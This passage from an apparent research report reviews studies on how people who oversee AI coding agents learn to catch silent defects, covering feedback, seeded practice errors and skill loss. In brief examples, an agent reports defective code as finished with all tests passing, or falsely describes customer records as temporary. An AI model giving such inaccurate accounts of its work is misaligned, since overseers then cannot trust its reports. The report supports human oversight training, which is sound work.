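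The researchers would also have to record which model wrote each output. If an agent's later mistakes are easier to spot, reviewers will catch more of them without having learned anything. Comparing new and experienced reviewers on the same model's outputs in the same month would help show whether reviewers had improved or the mistakes had become easier to spot, provided the experienced reviewers did not choose the easier pull requests.

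## What changes when overseers are shown their misses

Researchers who plant defects can tell overseers exactly which ones they missed, something that rarely happens in everyday work. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with 36 programmers, who resolved 28% of silent defects before seeing their results and 51% afterwards. The improvement suggests learning, but because every participant saw their results, the study alone cannot show how much seeing them contributed. Experiments that give feedback to some people and withhold it from others help to measure its effect, though few involve agents.

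### Two rounds with a coding agent

Each participant worked through six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could hand over a function only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

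After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then started a second round with three other tasks. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one person did not attempt the last task). The researchers also used activity logs, messages to the agent and some video to work out how far each person had got towards finding each defect.

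| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

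Nearly everyone did some extra checking in the first round, so people were no more likely to do it in the second, but they got more out of it. Of those whose checks produced revealing evidence, 11 of 15 recognised the defect in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. We calculate that about half of the rise in recognition came from reading the evidence better and half from producing such evidence more often. The contribution from producing more evidence is less certain. When the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the rises in recognition and resolution were unlikely to be chance, but the rises in relevant checks and revealing evidence could have been.

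One participant described a good check on a task to merge duplicate labels regardless of capitalization. They noticed that the supplied example didn't test capitals, so they wrote a test that did, and the code failed it. Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work, but only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. On the tasks they resolved, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that people would have caught the defects they missed if they had inspected for longer.

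Seeing the results barely changed people's confidence in their judgements. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, although 26 of the 36 participants had just left a silent defect in their code. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. But finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

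Skill in Python predicted success, but experience with agent tools didn't. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing the language helps more than being used to delegating to agents.

### After a visible failure

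A visible failure might put people on their guard. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The researchers read this as a possible sign that renewed attention fades after a single success. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the 9% success rate is oddly low. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the failure raised their attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to around 40%. Those six people may have been weaker at the task. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted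 for task difficulty, but that adjustment cannot correct for which six people happened to be in the group.

The 50% rate directly after a failure is also not much higher than 40%, so the experiment provides little evidence that encountering a visible failure makes people better at finding silent defects, even for one task.

### Did the results cause the improvement?

By the second round, participants had used the interface for three more tasks and knew what sort of task to expect, so they might have improved even without seeing any results. Measuring that improvement would require a comparison group.

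Participants may also have learned more about the experiment than about code from seeing their results. One participant, after learning that a task had failed, suspected "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second round. The suspicion was sensible, since a third of the tasks did contain a hidden defect. But someone who checks harder because they expect traps may stop doing so when they return to ordinary work. Each participant also did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so anyone who noticed that the second task had been the faulty one could have guessed where to look in the next round.

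Some of the improvement could have come from one specific lesson. In one task, the agent kept the first reading from each machine when it should have kept the latest. In a task from the other set, it kept the first request from each member when it should have kept the earliest. Someone who had learned about one of these defects would have found the other easier to spot.

The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 noticed and fixed code that treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. Because each person had only one silent defect per round, the chance assignment of tasks could affect the results a lot. However, the two sets were about equally hard overall, with 14 of 36 defects resolved in one and 14 of 35 in the other, and the improvement remained after adjusting for individual tasks. Uneven difficulty is therefore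 unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Each round included a task with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people "repaired" it. Without this false-alarm rate, we cannot calculate sensitivity as in the worked example of d′, or tell whether people became more suspicious of good work. Suspicion alone could not have produced the whole gain, because participants got credit only for fixing the actual defect, not for objecting to more functions. However, suspicion could have led them to put in extra effort, which could have produced the gain.

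Nobody tested the participants again days or weeks later, so even if they learned something from the results, it might not have lasted.

A fairer test would show the results to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the other half stayed at 28% in the second round while the informed half reached 51%, the experiment would need about 67 people per group by the usual formula, assuming each person had one silent defect in that round. But if familiarity with the tasks alone raised the uninformed group to 40%, it would need nearly 320 per group. Giving each person several defects would reduce these numbers. The study of 36 people would have been far too small to settle the question even if it had included a comparison group.

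### Feedback and joint performance

Researchers have run many experiments on decisions made with AI help, but they have mostly neglected feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, and none varied whether people received it. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback.

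The original review found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues asked whether this was partly because people had no chance to learn. They measured joint performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (score of person and AI together − score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of zero means the person and the AI together did as well as the better of the two alone. If the better one alone averages 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.30 means the pair averages 73%.

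| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges likely to contain the true value under the statistical model. When the AI explained its answers and people got no feedback, joint performance was clearly negative. With feedback it was probably positive, but the interval includes zero and some negative values. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people find out whether the AI is reliable. Without feedback, a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

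The evidence for this interpretation is thin. The favourable figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations. Those four used tasks such as predicting whether offenders would reoffend, judging the tone of product reviews and labelling images. These studies may have differed from the others in many ways besides feedback. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but they say that only experiments can show whether feedback was the cause.

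Joint performance can also rise without the person becoming a better overseer. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right. An overseer catches and corrects 8 of the 20 errors but also replaces 13 correct answers with wrong ones, so together they get 75 right. Feedback then convinces the overseer that the AI is usually right, and they stop intervening. The pair now gets 80 right, five more than before, but the overseer's catch rate has fallen from 40% to zero.

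There is some evidence that people learn in this way. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to side with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals. This is useful for getting more answers right, but it doesn't help anyone spot the AI's mistakes.

### Experiments that randomise feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. After seeing an AI's estimate for the same couple, they could revise their own. A random half learned after each revision what the couple had decided, and some participants in each half also saw an explanation of the AI's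 estimates.

The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has moved halfway. Feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, and the second reduction could easily be due to chance.

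Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often went against the AI when following it on an earlier couple had led them astray. Much of this was probably a reaction to noise, since one surprising couple is very weak evidence about the AI's next estimate.

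Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together than separately, either for reliance on the AI or for accuracy. This counts against the pattern in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, because this study randomly assigned participants to each combination. But the explanations were bar charts of the factors behind a dating prediction, and feedback on a dozen couples may be too little to show whether such charts help. Neither result is strong evidence about agents that explain their code.

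The experiments also couldn't show whether feedback improved people's own judgement of couples, because participants made all their unaided estimates before they received any feedback.

A newer experiment shows more directly what people learn from feedback about an adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In one version, with 420 students, the chatbot argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. Students were also randomly assigned either to be told the right answer after each discussion or not. The fifth question was one that every student had first answered correctly and with high confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage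 of students who gave in, among those who chatted with it.

| First four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot always right | 67% | 38% |
| Chatbot always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Each of these students approved an error. Feedback reduced such misses from 48% to 21% after four wrong answers from the chatbot, but raised them from 38% to 67% after four right answers. It seems to have taught students how far to trust the chatbot rather than how to recognise a bad argument, since that skill should have reduced misses in both rows.

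The students had good reason to trust an adviser with a perfect record more than one that was always wrong. But an overseer's job is to catch the mistakes of a generally good agent, and a good record is misleading when the agent makes one. Telling overseers only that the agent's last 50 functions were fine could leave them less prepared for a defect in the next one.

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how many students gave in on the fifth question. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their minds after an AI's recommendation, participants also received no feedback, and the group as a whole showed no learning. People therefore don't seem to learn even how reliable their adviser is from repetition without feedback, at least in short sessions.

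The chatbot experiment is a limited guide to overseeing agents. The model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. The instructions also forbade students to look anything up, whereas someone who reviews code can test a persuasive claim by running the function.

Even when doctors see the correct diagnosis after every case, how often they follow an AI's suggestions still varies with how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 written cases each, with suggestions from a simulated AI, and asked after every case how much they trusted it. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, doctors switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct suggestions that contradicted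 them, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers did not vary the feedback or assign trust levels, so weaker doctors may simply have trusted the AI more. But the result shows that regular feedback does not always lead people to judge each case on its merits.

Feedback can improve the judgement itself when people have to examine the material. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and judged which was which. A randomly chosen half were told after each pair whether they had been right. This group became more accurate, and the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance.

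Each pair contained exactly one passage of each kind, so nobody could score better by becoming more suspicious of everything. The feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. People without feedback made the most errors when they felt surest, while those who received it largely avoided this problem. The confidence of the programmers who used the coding agent hardly changed, perhaps because they saw results for only three tasks, whereas the people given feedback here had 17 pairs to learn from.

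Students who practised matching faces in the experiment by White and colleagues improved in a similar way. In both experiments, people had to find the answer in the photos or passages in front of them. In the speed-dating and chatbot experiments, people had to decide whether to follow an adviser, and feedback mainly changed how much they relied on it. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this pattern is plausible but not established. Overseers of agents can inspect the code or decide that the agent is usually right, and feedback may strengthen whichever they were already doing.

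### What the feedback should contain

The programmers failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and how they failed shows what they would have needed to learn. In six cases they relied on the required checks alone. In 23 they did only general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In these 34 cases, they never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five more they had the evidence on the screen but did not recognise it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

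An overseer could not learn from a verdict alone which of these things went wrong, so useful feedback also identifies the missed cue and a check that would have exposed the defect. The table gives both for three defects from the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, with checks based on the researchers' account of what reveals each defect.

| Verdict | Missed cue | Check that exposes the defect |
|---|---|---|
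| You approved a timetable that merges separate classes | The code counts two classes as overlapping if one ends exactly when the next begins | Enter two back-to-back classes in one room, which should stay separate |
| You approved attendance lists that leave people out | The code keeps one list of members already seen and uses it for every class | Sign one member in to two classes, and look for the name on both lists |
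| You approved a list of labels that still contains duplicates | The code ignores capital letters when it merges labels but not when it sorts them | Enter "HIIT" and "hiit", which should end up as one label |

Besides illustrating the cue, the check lets overseers see the defect for themselves instead of taking the trainer's word for it. It also protects against bad lessons, because a trainer who has misunderstood the defect will find that the check does not fail as predicted. This is a considerable advantage of well-understood tasks over jobs such as reviewing research plans.

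When an overseer had the evidence but misread it, the feedback should point to their own test, for example, "Your third test returned two labels, and the right answer was one." This overseer already knows what to test, but may need to write down the expected answer before running the code so that a wrong one stands out.

Nobody seems to have compared these kinds of feedback among overseers of agents, so the case for including the cue and the check rests on reasoning and on results from related tasks. Milička and colleagues found that verdicts alone clearly improved performance, but their participants could compare two passages side by side. They also describe an earlier experiment on brief training in recognising machine-written text, in which labelled examples with the cues explained helped, but written advice about cues and labelled pairs with explanations produced no clear benefit. This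 suggests tying the cue to a piece of work the overseer has just judged rather than handing out a general list of warning signs.

In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, the AI explained its answer while the person was still deciding. An explanation of a miss comes after the decision, from someone who knows the truth, so the poor results for AI explanations without feedback are not evidence against explaining misses.

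Feedback also has to cover correct outputs. An overseer who hears only about their misses will reasonably conclude that they should object more often, and nobody will correct them when they reject sound work. When they reject a correct function, they should learn what made it look wrong and which test would have shown that it was right. For example, if the code that builds the timetable correctly keeps back-to-back classes apart, an overseer who suspected an error could have entered two such classes and seen that the result was right.

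## Building practice from work with seeded errors

A trainer can explain an error that a trainee missed only if the trainer knows about it. In ordinary work, that means checking every output thoroughly. It usually takes less work to start with outputs already known to be correct and insert a defect, called a seeded error, into some of them.

### Preparing a practice set

The procedure has five steps:

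1. Choose well-understood tasks, so that the trainer can prove which outputs are right.
2. Collect errors the agent has really made, from bug reports, later fixes and outputs that reviewers sent back. For each error, note the cue that gives it away and an input that exposes it.
3. Put some of these errors into correct outputs, and leave the other outputs alone.
4. Have the overseer judge each output before seeing any results. They say whether they would flag it, how suspicious they are and what they think is wrong.
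5. Reveal the verdict on every output, including the correct ones, together with any cue the overseer missed.

Suppose the agent has written a correct billing function with this loop:

```
for c in charges:
    if c.status == "approved":
        total += c.amount
    elif c.status == "refund":
        total -= c.amount
```

If the trainer deletes the last two lines, the function ignores refunds again. The trainer then checks that the tests the overseer will see still pass, so that they don't reveal the defect. The trainer's own fuller tests, which include a refund, must fail, confirming that the defect is real. The overseer should also see the agent's usual message that the function is finished and all tests pass, because they will see the same reassurance when they judge real work.

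Bug reports contain only errors that somebody noticed, so a practice set built from them alone will give overseers the same blind spots as everyday work. The trainer can find less obvious errors to add by thoroughly checking a random sample of approved outputs.

### A course where the AI was wrong on purpose

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) used seeded errors in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. In a graded assignment, 917 students worked on up to five small tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. They described each task in words, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the code.

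The platform tested the code before the student saw it and left failing code unchanged. If the code passed, the platform asked the same model for five versions, each with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first version that compiled but failed a test. One such bug counted every negative number twice. If none qualified, the student received the correct code. The platform kept a log of every change.

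The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. When the first code a student saw contained an injected bug, 68% of students began by editing the code and 31% by sending the model a new request. When it contained one of the model's own mistakes, 45% edited first and 52% sent a new request. Students changed a median of 4 characters after an injected bug and 24 after one of the model's own mistakes.

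Students' first response solved the problem 90% of the time after an injected bug and 51% of the time after one of the model's own mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues point out that this is not a fair comparison of difficulty, because the platform injected bugs only into correct code. The 90% also partly reflects the model's performance, because it includes students who asked for new code. The researchers counted this as a success if the model's next answer was correct before the platform put another bug in it. Among students who edited the code themselves after an injected bug, 92% got it working.

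The platform showed these students a failed test, and the instructions had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, so they did not have to notice the bugs themselves. They practised locating and repairing errors they already knew about, whereas an overseer must first suspect an error when no test reveals it. They also had little practice at accepting sound work, since only 7% of the model's responses contained correct code and 91% contained a bug.

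Many students felt they had learned something, and in a sample of 204 written comments they often mentioned understanding code and debugging. But the study had no comparison group and didn't later test students on code without the failed tests to guide them. Pădurean and colleagues leave such testing to future work. Their study shows that seeding errors can work in a large class, but we don't know whether it made students better at catching them. To train students to notice errors, the platform could hide the test results until they had accepted or flagged the code, and leave most of the code correct.

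### How often defects should appear

The trainer has to decide what share of the practice outputs should be defective. This matters because, in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

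When targets are rare, people mainly become less ready to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations but did not reliably change their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

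Some of this reluctance is sensible. If a missed defect and a wrong objection are equally costly, an overseer makes the fewest mistakes with this threshold:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Here p is the share of outputs that are defective, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to an overseer with a d′ of 1.1, as in the earlier example of 200 reviews.

| Share of outputs that are defective | Best threshold c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
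|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | 1.26 | 24% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 2.68 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

If only 5% of outputs are defective, this overseer will be right most often by approving almost everything. That is a bad policy if a defect can do serious harm. If missing a defect is 19 times as bad as wrongly objecting, the best threshold at a 5% defect rate falls to 0, the same as in the first row.

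Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted by nearly one standard deviation more in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. These people mostly heard that they had been right to report nothing, which probably strengthened their expectation that there was nothing to find. The studies may have differed in other ways, but Wolfe, in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a similar pattern among 803 people who judged images of skin lesions. They missed more cancers when 20% of the images showed cancer than when 50% did, but only if they received feedback.

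Telling overseers the result of every ordinary review could therefore discourage them from looking for defects. If 95% of the agent's work is sound, most of the feedback will encourage them to approve. A practice set with more defects gives them more reason to keep looking.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. In that method, people searched for rare targets without feedback, but had occasional bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search* describes an earlier version that failed because people returned to their old threshold for reporting a target as soon as a burst ended. Limiting feedback to the bursts worked better,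 but it also increased false alarms, so people may have become more suspicious without becoming more skilled.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra trials had to come in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Fifty extra trials with feedback helped students find more of the rare Ts, whether they came together or were scattered among the ordinary ones.

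In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra trial contained a T, they got better at finding Ts in the ordinary trials but no better at finding Os. When every extra trial contained an O, they improved only at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had practised most, but did not inspect more shapes overall, which may explain why they improved only at finding that target.

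The extra trials helped even without feedback, which seems to conflict with the face-matching experiment, where students who practised without feedback did not improve. The results may differ because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so they need no confirmation. An overseer who overlooks a missing refund rule has no such clear sign of the error, so feedback probably matters more in their practice.

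These letter searches are very different from code review. Becker and colleagues measured the benefit in the same session as the extra trials, and false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. Their results still suggest that a practice set should include each important kind of defect more than once. Results from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, reported by the Association for Psychological Science in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, suggest the same. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

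The seeded errors don't have to be exact copies of real ones. In the 2007 experiment, people searched for guns and knives, and the bursts contained different ones from the ordinary trials.

### Planted threats and planted failures

Many airports mix practice into real work. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, a computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately tells them that the threat was fictional. Screeners see more threats this way and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. Managers can also use the results to measure screeners' performance and may send those who score poorly for more training.

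Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, so the planted threats might not explain all of the improvement. Less encouragingly, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding images with known targets produced no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each case. Where a second reviewer is available, planted errors may therefore add little to immediate detection, though they could still help with training.

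People may need to experience a failure, since a warning can have less effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the aid to alert them, and overlooked fewer problems when it gave no alarm. This result is more hopeful than the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. But the same people checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were just as likely to act on a wrong one.

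The experiment was small, but it fits the finding that people who practised on Ts got no better at finding Os. An overseer who has practised only on missing cases may still believe an agent that wrongly describes a folder of customer records as temporary. A practice set should therefore include false statements by the agent as well as problems it fails to mention.

### Fifty practice items or two hundred ordinary reviews

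In the earlier example of missing feedback, an overseer reviewed 200 ordinary outputs, ten of which were defective. A practice set of 50 outputs can also contain ten defective ones. Suppose the same overseer reviews both sets, each time catching 30% of the defects and wrongly flagging about 5% of the correct outputs. Each output takes ten minutes to review, and feedback on each practice output takes another two.

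| | 50 practice items | 200 ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Defects missed | 7 | 7 |
| Misses the overseer learns about | 7 | About 2 |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | About 2 | About 10 |
| Wrong flags the overseer learns about | About 2 | Often none |
| Overseer's time | 10 hours | 33 hours |
| Misses revealed per ten hours | 7 | About 0.5 |

Practice reveals about 13 times as many misses per hour. If the practice works, the overseer will miss fewer defects as they work through the set, so this advantage will shrink.

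Practice also takes extra time that the table leaves out. The ten hours of practice are added to the ordinary reviews, which have to happen anyway. If the trainer needs half an hour to prepare and check each practice output, the set takes 25 hours to make. Checking the 200 ordinary outputs just as thoroughly would take 100 hours and reveal the same number of misses, though it would also uncover defects in real work. A team of ten overseers could share one practice set, which reduces the preparation to two and a half hours per overseer, but no overseer should use the same set twice.

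The trainer could randomly shuffle the 50 outputs and divide them into ten one-hour sessions of five outputs each, held twice a week for five weeks. Short sessions make sense because programmers in the pilot study by Kaufman and colleagues began to lose attention after ten items. With this shuffle, about three of the ten sessions will contain no defects.

The ten defects could cover five kinds, with two examples of each. An overseer who catches 30% of the defects of each kind has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of missing at least one of the two examples and getting feedback on it. If they miss the first, the second shows whether they have learned from it. With ten different kinds, the chance of missing the single example of a given kind is 70%, and there is no second example to test whether they have learned.

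A 20% defect rate is a compromise. At 5%, the trainer would need 200 outputs to include ten defects. At 50%, overseers would get less practice accepting sound work and might come to expect a defect in every other output. The visual search experiments don't show which rate is best for people who review agents' work.

### What can go wrong

Seeded errors can look artificial. The bugs that Pădurean and colleagues injected were mostly small changes, such as a wrong number or a reversed comparison, and an overseer who practises on these may learn to look for odd characters. But when an agent leaves out refunds, nothing in its output looks odd. A sign of this problem is that the overseer catches most seeded errors but few of the agent's own. To check for it, the trainer should include some outputs with the agent's original defects.

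To make seeded errors hard to recognise, the trainer can copy real errors closely and test the results on a colleague. The colleague sees 20 pairs of outputs, where one output in each pair contains a seeded error and the other a genuine agent error, and guesses which is seeded. Someone who cannot tell them apart will get about ten right, and will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the colleague gets 15 or more right, the seeded errors need more work.

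Overseers may also learn the trainer's habits. If every session contains exactly one defect, they may stop flagging outputs once they have found it. Shuffling the whole set across sessions prevents this. Overseers might also notice that seeded outputs have a later file date, or that the trainer's edits lack the agent's usual comments, and so flag the right outputs without being able to say what is wrong. To avoid this, the trainer can save all the files again at the same time and make harmless edits to some of the correct outputs too.

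Practice can make people suspicious of everything, as the rise in false alarms in the 2007 experiment suggests. This has happened when an overseer's false-alarm rate rises along with their catch rate while d′ stays about the same.

Feedback on wrong flags should limit this suspicion. The trainer should also tell overseers that practice contains more defects than real work, and explain the consequences of missing a defect and of raising a wrong objection. A later practice set with fewer defects can test whether overseers still catch them without flagging too much sound work. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment that raised detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. Trainers should not copy this, because overseers who believe false feedback will learn the wrong cues.

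The most serious danger is that a seeded error ends up in real work. A fictional gun exists only on the screener's screen, but a billing function with a seeded defect will charge members wrongly if someone puts it into use. Another agent might also read the faulty function and copy it. The trainer should keep practice outputs in a separate copy of the project that nobody can release code from, and delete that copy afterwards.

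The trainer also needs a list of every seeded error, like the log Pădurean and colleagues kept, and should search the real project for each one when practice ends. Any match, or any practice output the trainer cannot account for, may mean that an error has reached the real project. Running the trainer's fuller tests on the real project may also catch seeded errors that have changed too much for a simple search to find.

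Mixing seeded errors into live reviews, as airports do, increases this danger. It also means that an overseer who finds a real defect may assume the trainer planted it and already knows about it. If a team does this anyway, approving a seeded output should have no effect on the real project, and the overseer should be told immediately that the error was planted. They can then treat every other defect they find as real.

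## Keeping the knowledge that catching errors depends on

Practice with seeded errors assumes that overseers know what correct work looks like. Someone who doesn't understand refunds could read the billing function line by line and find nothing wrong. Many of today's overseers learned their subject by doing the work that agents now do. As people do less of that work, they need another way to gain and keep that knowledge.

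Reviewing alone may not preserve the knowledge needed to catch errors. Someone who writes a billing function has to decide how to handle refunds, whereas a reviewer can approve the code without noticing that decision. But a reviewer may see ten solutions in the time it takes to write one. Nobody seems to have compared, over months or years, people who only review with people who do the work themselves. The closest evidence comes from people who learned something new with AI help, and from doctors who were already experts before they started using AI.

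### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least weekly, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and code that retrieved records and dealt with any that were missing.

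Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant did not make people reliably faster, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

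The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. This matters for overseers, who have to find what is wrong with code as well as follow what it does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant got better at debugging because they had more errors to fix, typically three compared with one for people with the assistant. People learned important ideas from some of these errors, such as that a program must explicitly wait for certain jobs or they never run. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and they did not vary how many errors people met.

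### How people used the assistant

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the participants who had the assistant, and identified six ways of using it.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code and asked nothing else | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
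| Repeatedly had the AI check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Weighted by group size, the scores averaged about 33% for the 12 people in the first three rows and about 69% for the 12 in the last three. The second group therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI. Using an assistant does not seem to prevent learning as long as people keep trying to understand the code.

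However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The highest score also comes from only two people. To show that the way of working made the difference, an experiment would have to assign people to each one.

People who had the AI check their code learned least and took longest. Overseers often do the same when they ask an agent to check its own work. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores, so effort that requires no thought may not help people learn.

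### What the experiment leaves open

The whole study lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. They were also new to the library, so the results don't show whether experts lose knowledge they already have.

The study did not test supervision either. Nobody had to decide whether to approve finished work, and no group had instructions to review the assistant's code thoroughly. The results show that people often learn less when AI does part of the work, but not how much they could learn from careful review.

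Another experiment suggests the loss lasts at least two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI users scored higher on the programming tasks (89% against 69%) but remembered less immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). They also spent about a third less time on the tasks, which may partly explain why they remembered less.

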